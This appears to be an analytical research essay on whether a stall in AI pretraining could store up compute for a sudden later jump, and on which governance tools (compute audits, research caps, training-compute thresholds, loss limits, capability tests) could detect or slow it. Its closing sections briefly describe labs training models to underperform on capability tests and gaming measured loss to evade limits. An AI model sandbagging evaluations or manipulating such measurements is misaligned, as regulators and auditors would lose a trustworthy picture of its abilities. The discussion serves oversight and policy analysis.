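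Data centers that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which mainly threatens their supply of new chips. Earlier guidance from May 2026 was more lenient and did not require genuine data center operators to stop their existing activities (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

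The rule soon put about 300 MW back on the rental market, according to the SemiAnalysis data relayed by 华尔街见闻. Depending on the chips, that is 210,000 to 360,000 H100e, or a fifth to a third of the computing capacity Chinese companies owned a year earlier. The American government had changed who could use these chips, although it neither owned nor moved them. It did not choose who would get them next, and any lab outside the embargoed countries could bid.

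### Does the discoverer or the largest owner gain more?

The company that makes the breakthrough may well be the one that owns the most compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Large labs can test ideas at scale and pay for the best researchers. Smaller labs have some advantage with risky ideas, since a failed training run costs them less and they have to save compute when chips are short. A pretraining stall might strengthen that advantage if the large labs kept refining methods they had already invested in.

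If a smaller lab did find the method first, its lead would depend on how fast others could copy it. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though DeepMind had published limited information. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using a fraction of the training compute. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and hearing that a method works encourages others to try it. More generally, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

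A simple calculation shows how much a head start is worth. Suppose the discoverer uses the same amount of compute on the method every month, and a competitor with k times as much starts L months later. Both have used the same total after

t = kL / (k − 1)

months. With a head start of four months, a competitor with ten times the compute draws level after 4.4 months, less than two weeks after it starts. One with twice the compute needs eight months. If the competitor has only 10 percent more, about the gap between OpenAI's and DeepMind's medians, it takes 44 months. A head start is therefore worth little to a small lab against a giant and a great deal to one giant against another.

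The calculation probably overstates how easily the competitor could catch up. Even if the competitor learned the method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months for its own training run. Meanwhile, the discoverer could use its better model to speed up its research or earn money for more chips. But a discoverer that rents its chips may be unable to expand if their owners want to use the capacity themselves.

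A startup with 2,000 chips would need a partner almost at once. Renting 100,000 H200s for three months would cost about $1.1 billion at the $5 per chip-hour SpaceX was asking in November 2026, and the startup would have to raise that money and find someone with a cluster that size. Investors might provide the money if the early results were convincing. The cluster's owner could also ask for access to the method or a share of the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic while supplying it with compute. The startup would probably become rich, but the cluster's owner could gain much of the control over the scaled-up system.

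Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without learning the method behind it, by training their own models on its outputs. This is called distillation, and about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it. The discoverer can prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it then gives up revenue that would help it rent more chips.

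## How fast could a new method scale up on installed hardware?

OpenAI could in principle have done a training run of more than 2 × 10^27 operations with half of the chips it used in December 2025. That is over 20 times the limit Anthropic gave for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The lab would probably need about a year to get from the discovery of a new method to a run that size, roughly two years less than if it had to build the capacity first. Even so, the run might not put AI ahead of where steady growth would have taken it, especially after a long stall.

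### How large a run could a fleet do?

If all of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e worked on one training run for 100 days at 30 percent utilization, they would perform

1,740,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.5 × 10^27 operations

The table compares this and two smaller shares of the fleet with a run of 10^26 operations, the limit that Kaplan gave for most 2026 Claude models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that limit covers both RL and pretraining.

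| Share of OpenAI's fleet | H100e | Operations in 100 days | Multiple of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.74 million | 4.5 × 10^27 | 45 |
| Half | 870,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 23 |
| Idle chips, if 7% are idle | 122,000 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3 |

These are upper bounds. A lab can rarely use its whole fleet for one run, because it has customers to serve and its chips are of different types and at different sites. Even the largest single sites could do only about 1.3 to 1.4 × 10^27 operations in that time. Idle chips are usually too scattered to work together. Utilization could also be lower, since Reflection got only about 14 percent of peak speed over its whole pretraining run. However, training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could roughly double the totals.

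The comparison also depends on the size of the earlier run. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, guesses that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 each took about 3 × 10^26 operations, on 100,000 H100s for three and a half months. Half of OpenAI's fleet could do a run 7.5 times that size, while the idle chips could only match it. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, and says Anthropic has delayed it until January 2027. If pretraining keeps growing like this, a successor method will have much less room to scale up.

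### From a discovery to a full-scale run

Suppose a few researchers at a lab get a promising result with a new method on a small cluster. They reproduce the result, then try the method in larger and larger runs. Meanwhile, engineers adapt the code to large clusters, other staff collect data, and managers decide which customers and projects will lose their chips. The durations below are rough estimates.

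| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the first result | 1 week | 2 months |
| Tests at rising scale | 2 months | 9 months |
| Code for a large cluster (during the tests) | 1 month | 6 months |
| Data or training tasks (during the tests) | none | 9 months |
| Gathering chips (during the tests) | days | 3 months |
| Full-scale training | 100 days | 5 months, with restarts |
| Evaluation | 2 weeks | 3 months |
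| Total | about 6 months | about 19 months |

Most of the testing time goes to working out why a run failed and which settings to change, rather than to the computing itself. At 30 percent utilization, 50,000 H100s could do a run of 10^24 operations in less than a day and one of 10^25 in about eight days, though a small model couldn't keep that many chips busy. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argues that AI progress trails growth in compute because labs have to learn how to do much larger runs and find data for them. AI Impacts similarly expects a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the lab did one of 10^27 a year earlier.

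A lab in a hurry could skip some of the tests, but it would risk wasting a large run on a fault that a smaller test could have revealed. At $2 per chip-hour, running half of OpenAI's fleet for 100 days would cost about $4.2 billion.

Building new capacity for the same run would take much longer. The lab would need about 0.7 GW of new equipment, which would cost around $32 billion at the prices given earlier. Epoch AI expects projects of about that size to take two to three years. Training and evaluation would add four to eight months, for a total of 28 to 44 months even if the lab ordered everything on the day of the discovery. The wait could be longer if chip makers had cut back during the stall, because new chip factory equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

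Installed hardware would therefore save the lab about two years. It would save much less time on a run of 10^26 operations, which needs only about 39,000 H100s for 100 days. A lab could buy that many in about half a year and would spend much of that time on tests anyway.

Epoch AI also expects investors to pay for new capacity in roughly tenfold steps and to check the returns before each step. A lab using installed hardware can scale up in the same steps without waiting for a new building each time.

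AI systems that help with research could shorten the early steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably explains most of the difference. Suppose a scale-up would otherwise take six months of replication and tests, just over three months of training and two months of evaluation. Doubling the speed of replication and tests would cut the total from about 11 months to 8. The training run and any notice the lab has to give its tenants would take as long as before.

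### How fast reinforcement learning grew

The nearest precedent for scaling up a new method on installed hardware is the growth of RL after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1 and released it four months after o1, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*. OpenAI hasn't published the absolute figures. DeepSeek's R1, which was about as good as o1, probably used about 6 × 10^23 operations for RL, or about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The RL cost around $1 million.

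xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. If o1 used as much RL compute as R1, and half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations went to RL, the largest RL runs grew about 400-fold in the ten months after OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. That is a tenfold increase every 3.8 months, close to the pace from o1 to o3. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, later said it had used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

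At first, RL needed so little compute that it displaced almost nothing else. Later it took the place of larger base models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through RL and other post-training.

A successor to pretraining might not grow as quickly as RL did. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so the ten months leave out a year or more of research. RL also started from finished pretrained models and could grow several hundredfold before it matched the largest runs. A method that needed 10^26 operations to match existing models could grow only about 23-fold on half of OpenAI's fleet. After that, it could grow only as fast as labs added compute. Epoch AI expected RL's growth to slow in the same way, from tenfold every few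 months to about fourfold a year.

The first version of the new method brought a larger gain than the tenfold scale-up that followed. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, Kaplan gives o1 a score of 142.5, which is 15.5 points above GPT-4o's 127. The step to o3, at 149, added 6.5 points. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also attributes o1's gain to a better method rather than to much more training compute. A breakthrough can therefore bring a large improvement before anyone uses spare hardware.

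A 400-fold increase in RL compute coincided with what looked like faster but steady progress across the industry, rather than a sudden jump. Capability scores rose faster, as described earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the length of the tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024.

o3 gained 6.5 points over o1 for each tenfold increase in compute. If a new method improved at the same rate, a run 23 times as large would add about 9 points. That is seven or eight months of progress at the pace since reasoning models appeared, 14 points a year. The estimate is very rough, because o3 may have had other improvements and a new method could benefit from compute much more or much less than RL did.

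### Did RL make good use of the compute?

Ord argues that OpenAI's o1 improved less from additional RL compute than from additional inference compute. In the charts OpenAI published when it announced o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same number of points, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the RL compute.

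On Ord's account, labs could afford this only because they started from so little. If RL takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by about 9 percent. If RL already takes as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large:

(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

Ord concludes that future gains from RL will come mostly from letting models reason for longer, which takes more compute every time someone uses them. A new method with the same weakness would need much of the installed hardware for inference, and one huge training run would add little.

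Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often yields larger gains than extra RL, but doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from few data points. RL methods have probably also improved since then. In one study at much smaller scales, a tenfold increase in compute improved performance more than twice as much with a newer method as with an older one.

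Long reasoning also gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems on a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result, at roughly a third of the cost.

Growth in the capability indexes did not slow in 2026, which is some evidence against Ord's expectation of a slowdown. But OpenAI had improved its pretraining by then, so RL may not be the reason. Ord's point about starting small still applies to an overhang. Labs could scale RL cheaply because they had spent so little on it, and a new method would have the same advantage only while its runs used far less compute than the fleet could support.

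### Could a stall store up a jump?

One argument for a sudden jump is that a lab could make its largest run many times larger within about a year. A promising method would also attract most of the industry's researchers at once, and competition would give each lab a reason to cut its tests short. After training, a lab could run many copies of the model on the same chips and use some of them to improve the method further.

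A stall could also leave behind ideas that work only in large runs. Davidson gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. In a small test, researchers could easily mistake the factor of 1.1 for noise and drop the idea. If labs do no larger runs for several years, they may collect a number of ideas like this without knowing how good they are.

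In that example, the saving grows by a factor of about 1.3 with each tenfold increase in compute. If the pattern continued, the design would need about 5.2 times less compute than the older one at 10^26 operations, and 7.3 times less at 2.3 × 10^27. The 23-fold larger run would then improve the model as much as a 32-fold increase would have with the older design. Combining several such ideas could make the improvement larger.

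But scale-dependent ideas also make the scale-up slower. Researchers can't tell from small runs which ideas will work in large ones, so they need a series of large runs. Davidson thinks scale dependence makes little difference to normal estimates of algorithmic progress, because labs probably compare their methods every few months and compute grows only modestly in between. His reasoning doesn't apply to a return after a stall, when the largest run might grow 23-fold in a year.

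Research might also continue at a good pace during a stall. The commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Labs would learn to make better use of the compute and staff they had. Some of this progress would reach products during the stall, so any jump would start from a higher level.

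### Data may run out before the chips

A larger run usually needs more data. Pretraining takes about

C = 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a very sparse mixture-of-experts model learns best from about 240 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/240 gives

D = √(40C)

A run of 10^26 operations would then need about 63 trillion tokens, and a run of 2.3 × 10^27 would need about 300 trillion. The largest datasets disclosed by the spring of 2025 contained 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Training on the same text about five times works nearly as well as having five times as much text, so the lab could get the equivalent of 200 trillion tokens. Each further repetition helps less. A data shortage would therefore reduce the gain from the larger run but not eliminate it.

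The new method might need much less data, which could be why it overtakes today's models. But it might need a different kind, such as video or records of an AI system acting in some environment. RL already has this problem. Epoch AI points out that developers may not be able to find or write enough difficult, varied tasks.

If a shortage of researchers is the limit, extra chips help even less. A lab might have the hardware for a run of 10^27 operations but only a few staff who understand the method well enough to fix it when it fails.

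### What other technologies suggest

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress. It finds no clear example in which something external halted a technology's progress, an important input kept improving, and the technology then caught up rapidly.

The land speed record came closest to an overhang. Progress nearly stopped in 1939, when the Second World War shifted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but did not quite return to the prewar trend before progress stopped again. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, so someone might have used a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake.

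AI Impacts is interested in the effects of a government pause, so it excludes technologies that slowed for internal reasons. It treats a surge from a new AI paradigm as a separate concern. A pretraining stall would be internal, so the excluded cases may be better parallels. Progress in fiber-optic cables had one long slowdown because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. After engineers made all three, performance quickly returned to the old trend. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when a new design appeared.

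These examples make rapid growth after a stall more plausible. In the fiber case, however, performance returned to the old trend but did not stay above it. It also isn't clear that spare equipment caused the rapid growth in either technology. Both could have sped up simply because the new designs were better.

One commenter wrote to AI Impacts to object that research into the technology itself limits most technologies, whereas compute may limit AI, so the lack of precedents is weak evidence about AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, people considered the US Navy between the world wars as a counterexample. The reply was that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation, and that the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

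### A stall would also reduce orders

AI Impacts suspects that overhangs are rare partly because a halt in a technology reduces demand for its inputs. Demand from aircraft makers kept jet engines improving even without record-breaking cars. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs. If a stall ended excitement about AI, investors could leave quickly and researchers would follow more slowly. The money might return soon after a breakthrough, but rebuilding research teams would take longer.

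People on LessWrong have had a similar debate about pausing large training runs. Critics of the overhang argument say that a pause would reduce investment in chip design, factories, data centers and research, and that labs could not fully catch up in a few months because some of that work has to happen in sequence. They also take the 2023 chip shortage as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would expand even more cautiously if their largest customers stopped buying.

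Their critics draw the opposite conclusion from the shortage, because if factories can't keep up with demand, somewhat weaker demand shortens the queue without reducing the number of chips made. They also expect customers to keep buying chips to run existing models. One critic calculates that a three-year pause could make the next training run 32,000 times as large in effect, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of 64 and labs' willingness to spend a factor of 8.

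The hardware factor is far too high for a fixed budget. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, or 2.7-fold over three years. This correction alone reduces the total from about 32,000 to 1,400. Labs also seem unlikely to become willing to spend twice as much every year during a pretraining stall, because they would have lost faith in the runs the money was for. Removing the spending factor as well leaves a total of about 175, most of it from assumed progress in algorithms.

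The critics are more convincing about a temporary legal limit than about a stall. Labs that expect a limit to end have a reason to keep buying chips, while labs in a stall don't know whether a better method will ever appear. Chips already on order could still arrive for a year or two. But a fleet that tripled every year would grow 27-fold in three years, whereas the company in the earlier example, which orders two years ahead, would have only nine times its original fleet even if it accepted its whole backlog. A stall can therefore leave a lab with a lot of unused capacity but much less hardware than continued growth would have given it.

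### Above which trend?

A new model could be far better than any model from the stall years and still be weaker than the models labs would have had without a stall. Suppose the largest run is 10^26 operations when the stall begins and stays there until someone discovers a successor method. A lab then needs one more year to complete a run on half of a fleet the size of OpenAI's in December 2025. Without the stall, the largest run would have grown fourfold a year, about the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier training compute. The last two columns show the lab's run divided by the largest run that steady growth would have produced by the same date.

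| Time from stall to discovery | Largest run with steady growth | Lab's run, if its fleet doesn't grow | Lab's run, if its fleet triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.4 times as large | 4.2 times as large |
| 2 years | 6.4 × 10^27 | 0.35 times as large | 1.1 times as large |
| 3 years | 2.6 × 10^28 | 0.09 times as large | 0.26 times as large |

In every row, the lab's run is at least 23 times as large as any run during the stall. It exceeds the trend without a stall only if the stall is short or many chips arrive during it. A lab that accepted the whole two-year backlog could stay ahead of that trend if the discovery came within about 2.8 years. Capability depends on more than compute, so a much better method could put AI ahead in any row. But labs might also have found that method without a stall, and they would have had more hardware for it.

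A jump above the stalled trend mainly shortens the time safety researchers have to study intermediate systems. With steady fourfold annual growth, a 23-fold increase takes about two and a quarter years. Labs would probably release several models along the way, and researchers could study each for months. After a stall, the same increase might take about a year. The intermediate models would be test runs that the lab examined for a few weeks, and outsiders might never see them.

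The stall would also have given researchers extra time beforehand. If it lasted two years, the lab would finish its large run three years after the stall began, about nine months later than with steady growth. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much researchers can learn from the older systems. AI Impacts argues that time is more useful when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. Two extra years with old transformers might help little if the successor works so differently that the old safety tests don't apply.

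The LessWrong opponents of the overhang worry reply that labs lose safety time only if they use up the spare hardware much faster than AI would otherwise have passed through the same stage. If that stage would have taken only a year or two, and the scale-up takes nearly as long, the loss is small. By the estimates above, labs would lose about eight months of work with intermediate systems if the scale-up took 19 months, and about 21 months if it took six.

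A jump is worse for safety if it takes AI above the trend that would have held without a stall, because a powerful system then also arrives earlier than people expected before the stall. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a small example of a jump above trend, though no general stall came before it. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made about half a year of normal progress in two months, which left it about four months ahead of schedule.

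A short stall could have a similar effect. If researchers found the successor after one year and the lab needed another year to scale it up, the large run would be ready two years after the stall began, three months earlier than with steady growth. Safety researchers would have spent the first year on systems that were no longer improving through larger runs, and would have only the second year to study the new kind of system.

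## What could give warning of a sudden scale-up, or slow it?

A lab that builds new capacity leaves traces long before the capacity is usable, because the lab has to order chips, apply for permits and power, and put up buildings that satellites can photograph. Switching installed chips to a new method requires none of these steps. Engineers change which jobs the scheduling software sends to the chips, and this doesn't require any change outside the building.

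Such a lab might be able to scale up without disturbing its customers. In December 2025, OpenAI could in principle have paused its other research and used the chips it had for that research, about half of its fleet, for a run of more than 2 × 10^27 operations, without ending a lease or buying a chip. Power readings would have given little warning, because the chips were already busy.

### Signs that would remain

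A lab that needs more chips than it has set aside for research must take them from tenants or customers. If it takes back chips it rents out, it must give notice, which is three months in SpaceX's contract with Anthropic. A tenant of that size would probably have to tell its investors. If the lab takes chips from its own customers, they may notice higher prices, tighter usage limits or a discontinued product. Rising internal use would be the most direct sign, but outsiders could only guess at it from spending on compute that grows much faster than sales, and companies publish their accounts months later.

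All of these signs also have ordinary causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of labs start a secret scale-up in a given quarter, and that 80 percent of those labs cancel leases, as do 20 percent of the others. A canceled lease raises the chance of a scale-up only from 1 percent to about 4 percent. If an unexplained cut in service is equally informative and independent of the first sign, the two together raise it to 14 percent.

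### Publishing how labs use their chips

Larsen and Dean propose replacing such guesses with audited figures from the labs' own records. Each lab would log every job, including the type of chip, the hours used and who started it. For a research job, it would also record the code, the datasets and any AI agent that launched the job. For a customer's request, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the lab later trains on the result.

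Second, the lab converts the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100e-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't. Research that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The lab also estimates how much of its compute is idle.

Third, the lab publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and likely errors. It also describes about 30 projects drawn at random from the work it has classified as not improving capabilities, and projects that use more compute are more likely to come up. If a tenth of that compute really went to capabilities work, and the descriptions made this plain, the sample would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time:

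1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If the share were only 2 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent.

Finally, an independent auditor checks the figures. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that labs publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. They would later move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs audits of how labs use their compute. An auditor has to check both that the chips it can see are doing what the lab reports and that the lab uses no others. Otherwise a lab could follow a rule on its visible chips and break it on others, such as rented ones. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside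 frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

The proposed disclosure would not warn the public if a lab paused its experiments to do one enormous training run, because the chips would stay within capabilities research and the published split wouldn't change. An auditor could see the run in the logs, and the lab could warn the public by also publishing the size of its largest job.

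Limits on AI research could also miss small experiments. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, but they treat jobs that need little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on total research, but a successor to pretraining would probably begin in such jobs.

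### A cap on capabilities research

Larsen and Dean would then have labs limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year. They think this delay probably wouldn't prevent an AI takeover by itself, and would use the year to set up a more durable policy.

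AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a similar plan, and its forecast gives an idea of what such estimates assume. The plan would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results labs publish, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. The forecast assumes that the limits start when AI can fully automate software engineering, and that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the compute would. The rest of the forecast depends on the forecasters' own median guesses about how fast AI would otherwise progress.

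A much simpler calculation gives a delay of about the same length as Larsen and Dean's. In their example, a lab without a cap spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. If its fleet triples every year, 15 percent of the fleet will equal 64 percent of the original fleet after

log₃(64 / 15) ≈ 1.3 years

The lab therefore reaches each level of research compute about 16 months later under the cap. Capabilities would be delayed by less than that if researchers made better use of their remaining compute, and by more if the cap also led the lab to buy fewer chips.

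Even a strict cap allows a large training run. The table applies these shares to the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI used in December 2025, and assumes that OpenAI puts the whole share into one run. The last row uses the error that Larsen and Dean think would remain after extra auditing measures, and assumes that this error is a share of the whole fleet.

| Share of the fleet | H100e | Operations in 100 days |
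|---|---|---|
| 64%, no cap | 1.1 million | 2.9 × 10^27 |
| 15%, the cap | 261,000 | 6.8 × 10^26 |
| 6%, possible auditing error | 104,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 operations, so a run that size could fall within an audit's margin of error. A cap on compute would slow the search for a new method by limiting experiments, but it would do much less to stop a lab that had already found a method needing little compute.

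The AI Futures Project also objects that a constant cap provides most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak, whereas the group thinks time is more valuable late in an intelligence explosion. A limit in one country can't last long if others continue. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped.

### What happens when the cap ends?

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that a cap that shifts chips to serving customers creates a compute overhang, since companies could move the chips back to research and cause a spike in progress. A lab that raised research's share of its compute from 15 percent back to 64 percent would have 4.3 times as much research compute, perhaps within weeks, which is an overhang of 0.63 orders of magnitude. The increase would be 4.3-fold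 however much the fleet had grown in the meantime.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time did good. The rule might also never end, or end gradually. If a regulator raised the cap by a third every three months, the lab would need about 15 months to get back to 64 percent, and evaluators could examine new models between steps.

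Lifland adds that a cap on research also slows the development of new algorithms. If labs only delayed their training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody was allowed to use at scale. This "software overhang" could cause a burst of progress when the runs resumed, and other countries could steal the methods in the meantime. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that limits on internal research compute are better than a six-month pause in training runs.

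The extra time helps more if labs use it for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that moves compute from customers to safety work, with most of the shift coming early. The extra safety work cuts a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. These results depend on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. Safety work also gains less compute in Larsen and Dean's example, where most of the freed compute goes to customers and the share for research unrelated to capabilities rises only from 4 to 11 percent.

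A gradual release works only while someone can enforce it. The AI Futures Project calls the compute that an international agreement would keep away from capabilities research "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It proposes threatening to destroy the data centers of any country that cheats. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that detecting a violation could take days, by which time an intelligence explosion might be under way or over. A new method that first needed months of tests and training would leave more time, but a country that already had a strong model could put copies of it to work on research almost at once.

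Shutting the chips down wouldn't remove the overhang, because a country could switch them back on. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean switching data centers off.

### Laws based on training compute

Existing laws mostly single out models for attention by the compute used to develop each one. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. About 3,900 H100s can reach the European threshold in 100 days, and reaching the Californian one in the same time takes ten times as many.

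These thresholds are easy to check and spare small developers, but a model trained with a more efficient method can fall below them. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took slightly under 4 × 10^24 operations in total. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, relying on 10^26 alone left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. If training became three times as efficient every year, that tenfold cut would offset about two years of efficiency gains.

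Under European law, a model can also qualify without meeting the compute threshold, if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or the European Commission decides that it has them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice, because regulators can't evaluate every model and need some way to choose which ones to evaluate. Choosing becomes harder if pretraining stalls and many more companies reach the frontier by other means.

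Caputo also describes a hardware-based rule in the American Executive Order 14110, which covered data centers able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A register of such sites would show where a sudden scale-up could happen, even before anyone had found the method.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki would base common limits partly on pretraining loss. Labs would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's reasoning. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

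A loss limit would still apply to a new pretraining method that reached the same loss with a hundredth of the operations, whereas a compute threshold might not. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of METR, who prefers loss for this reason, as much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Kaplan objects that loss misses whatever a model gains from RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show a similar mismatch:

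| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push labs toward more RL, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica notes that labs could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

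Kaplan's remaining objection is that labs can change the measured loss by adjusting their training or the format of the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the training code or briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit as a first standard that others could improve.

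A successor to pretraining might not have a comparable loss. Larsen and colleagues already see a difficulty if a lab trains a model to fill in missing words or predict several tokens at once. A model that learned mainly by acting in simulated worlds might never assign a probability to the next word. The limit would then apply only to the old models.

### Tests of what a model can do

Capability tests are the best of these measures for detecting a method that achieves a lot with little training compute. They showed o1's gain over GPT-4o, which a limit on loss would have missed. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and sharing the data with OpenAI and other labs.

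Such tests come later than a compute threshold, because a lab has to train a model before anyone can test it. But a lab would probably try a new method at increasing scale for two to nine months before a full run, and evaluators with access to those smaller models could see a steep improvement early enough to act. They would have to test for the right abilities, though, and Pachocki warns that today's tests may not cover the abilities that come next.

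A lab that wanted to avoid a limit could also train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the lab's research for signs that the lab had done this. Auditors can't check a model they don't know about, so capability limits also depend on finding all of a lab's chips.
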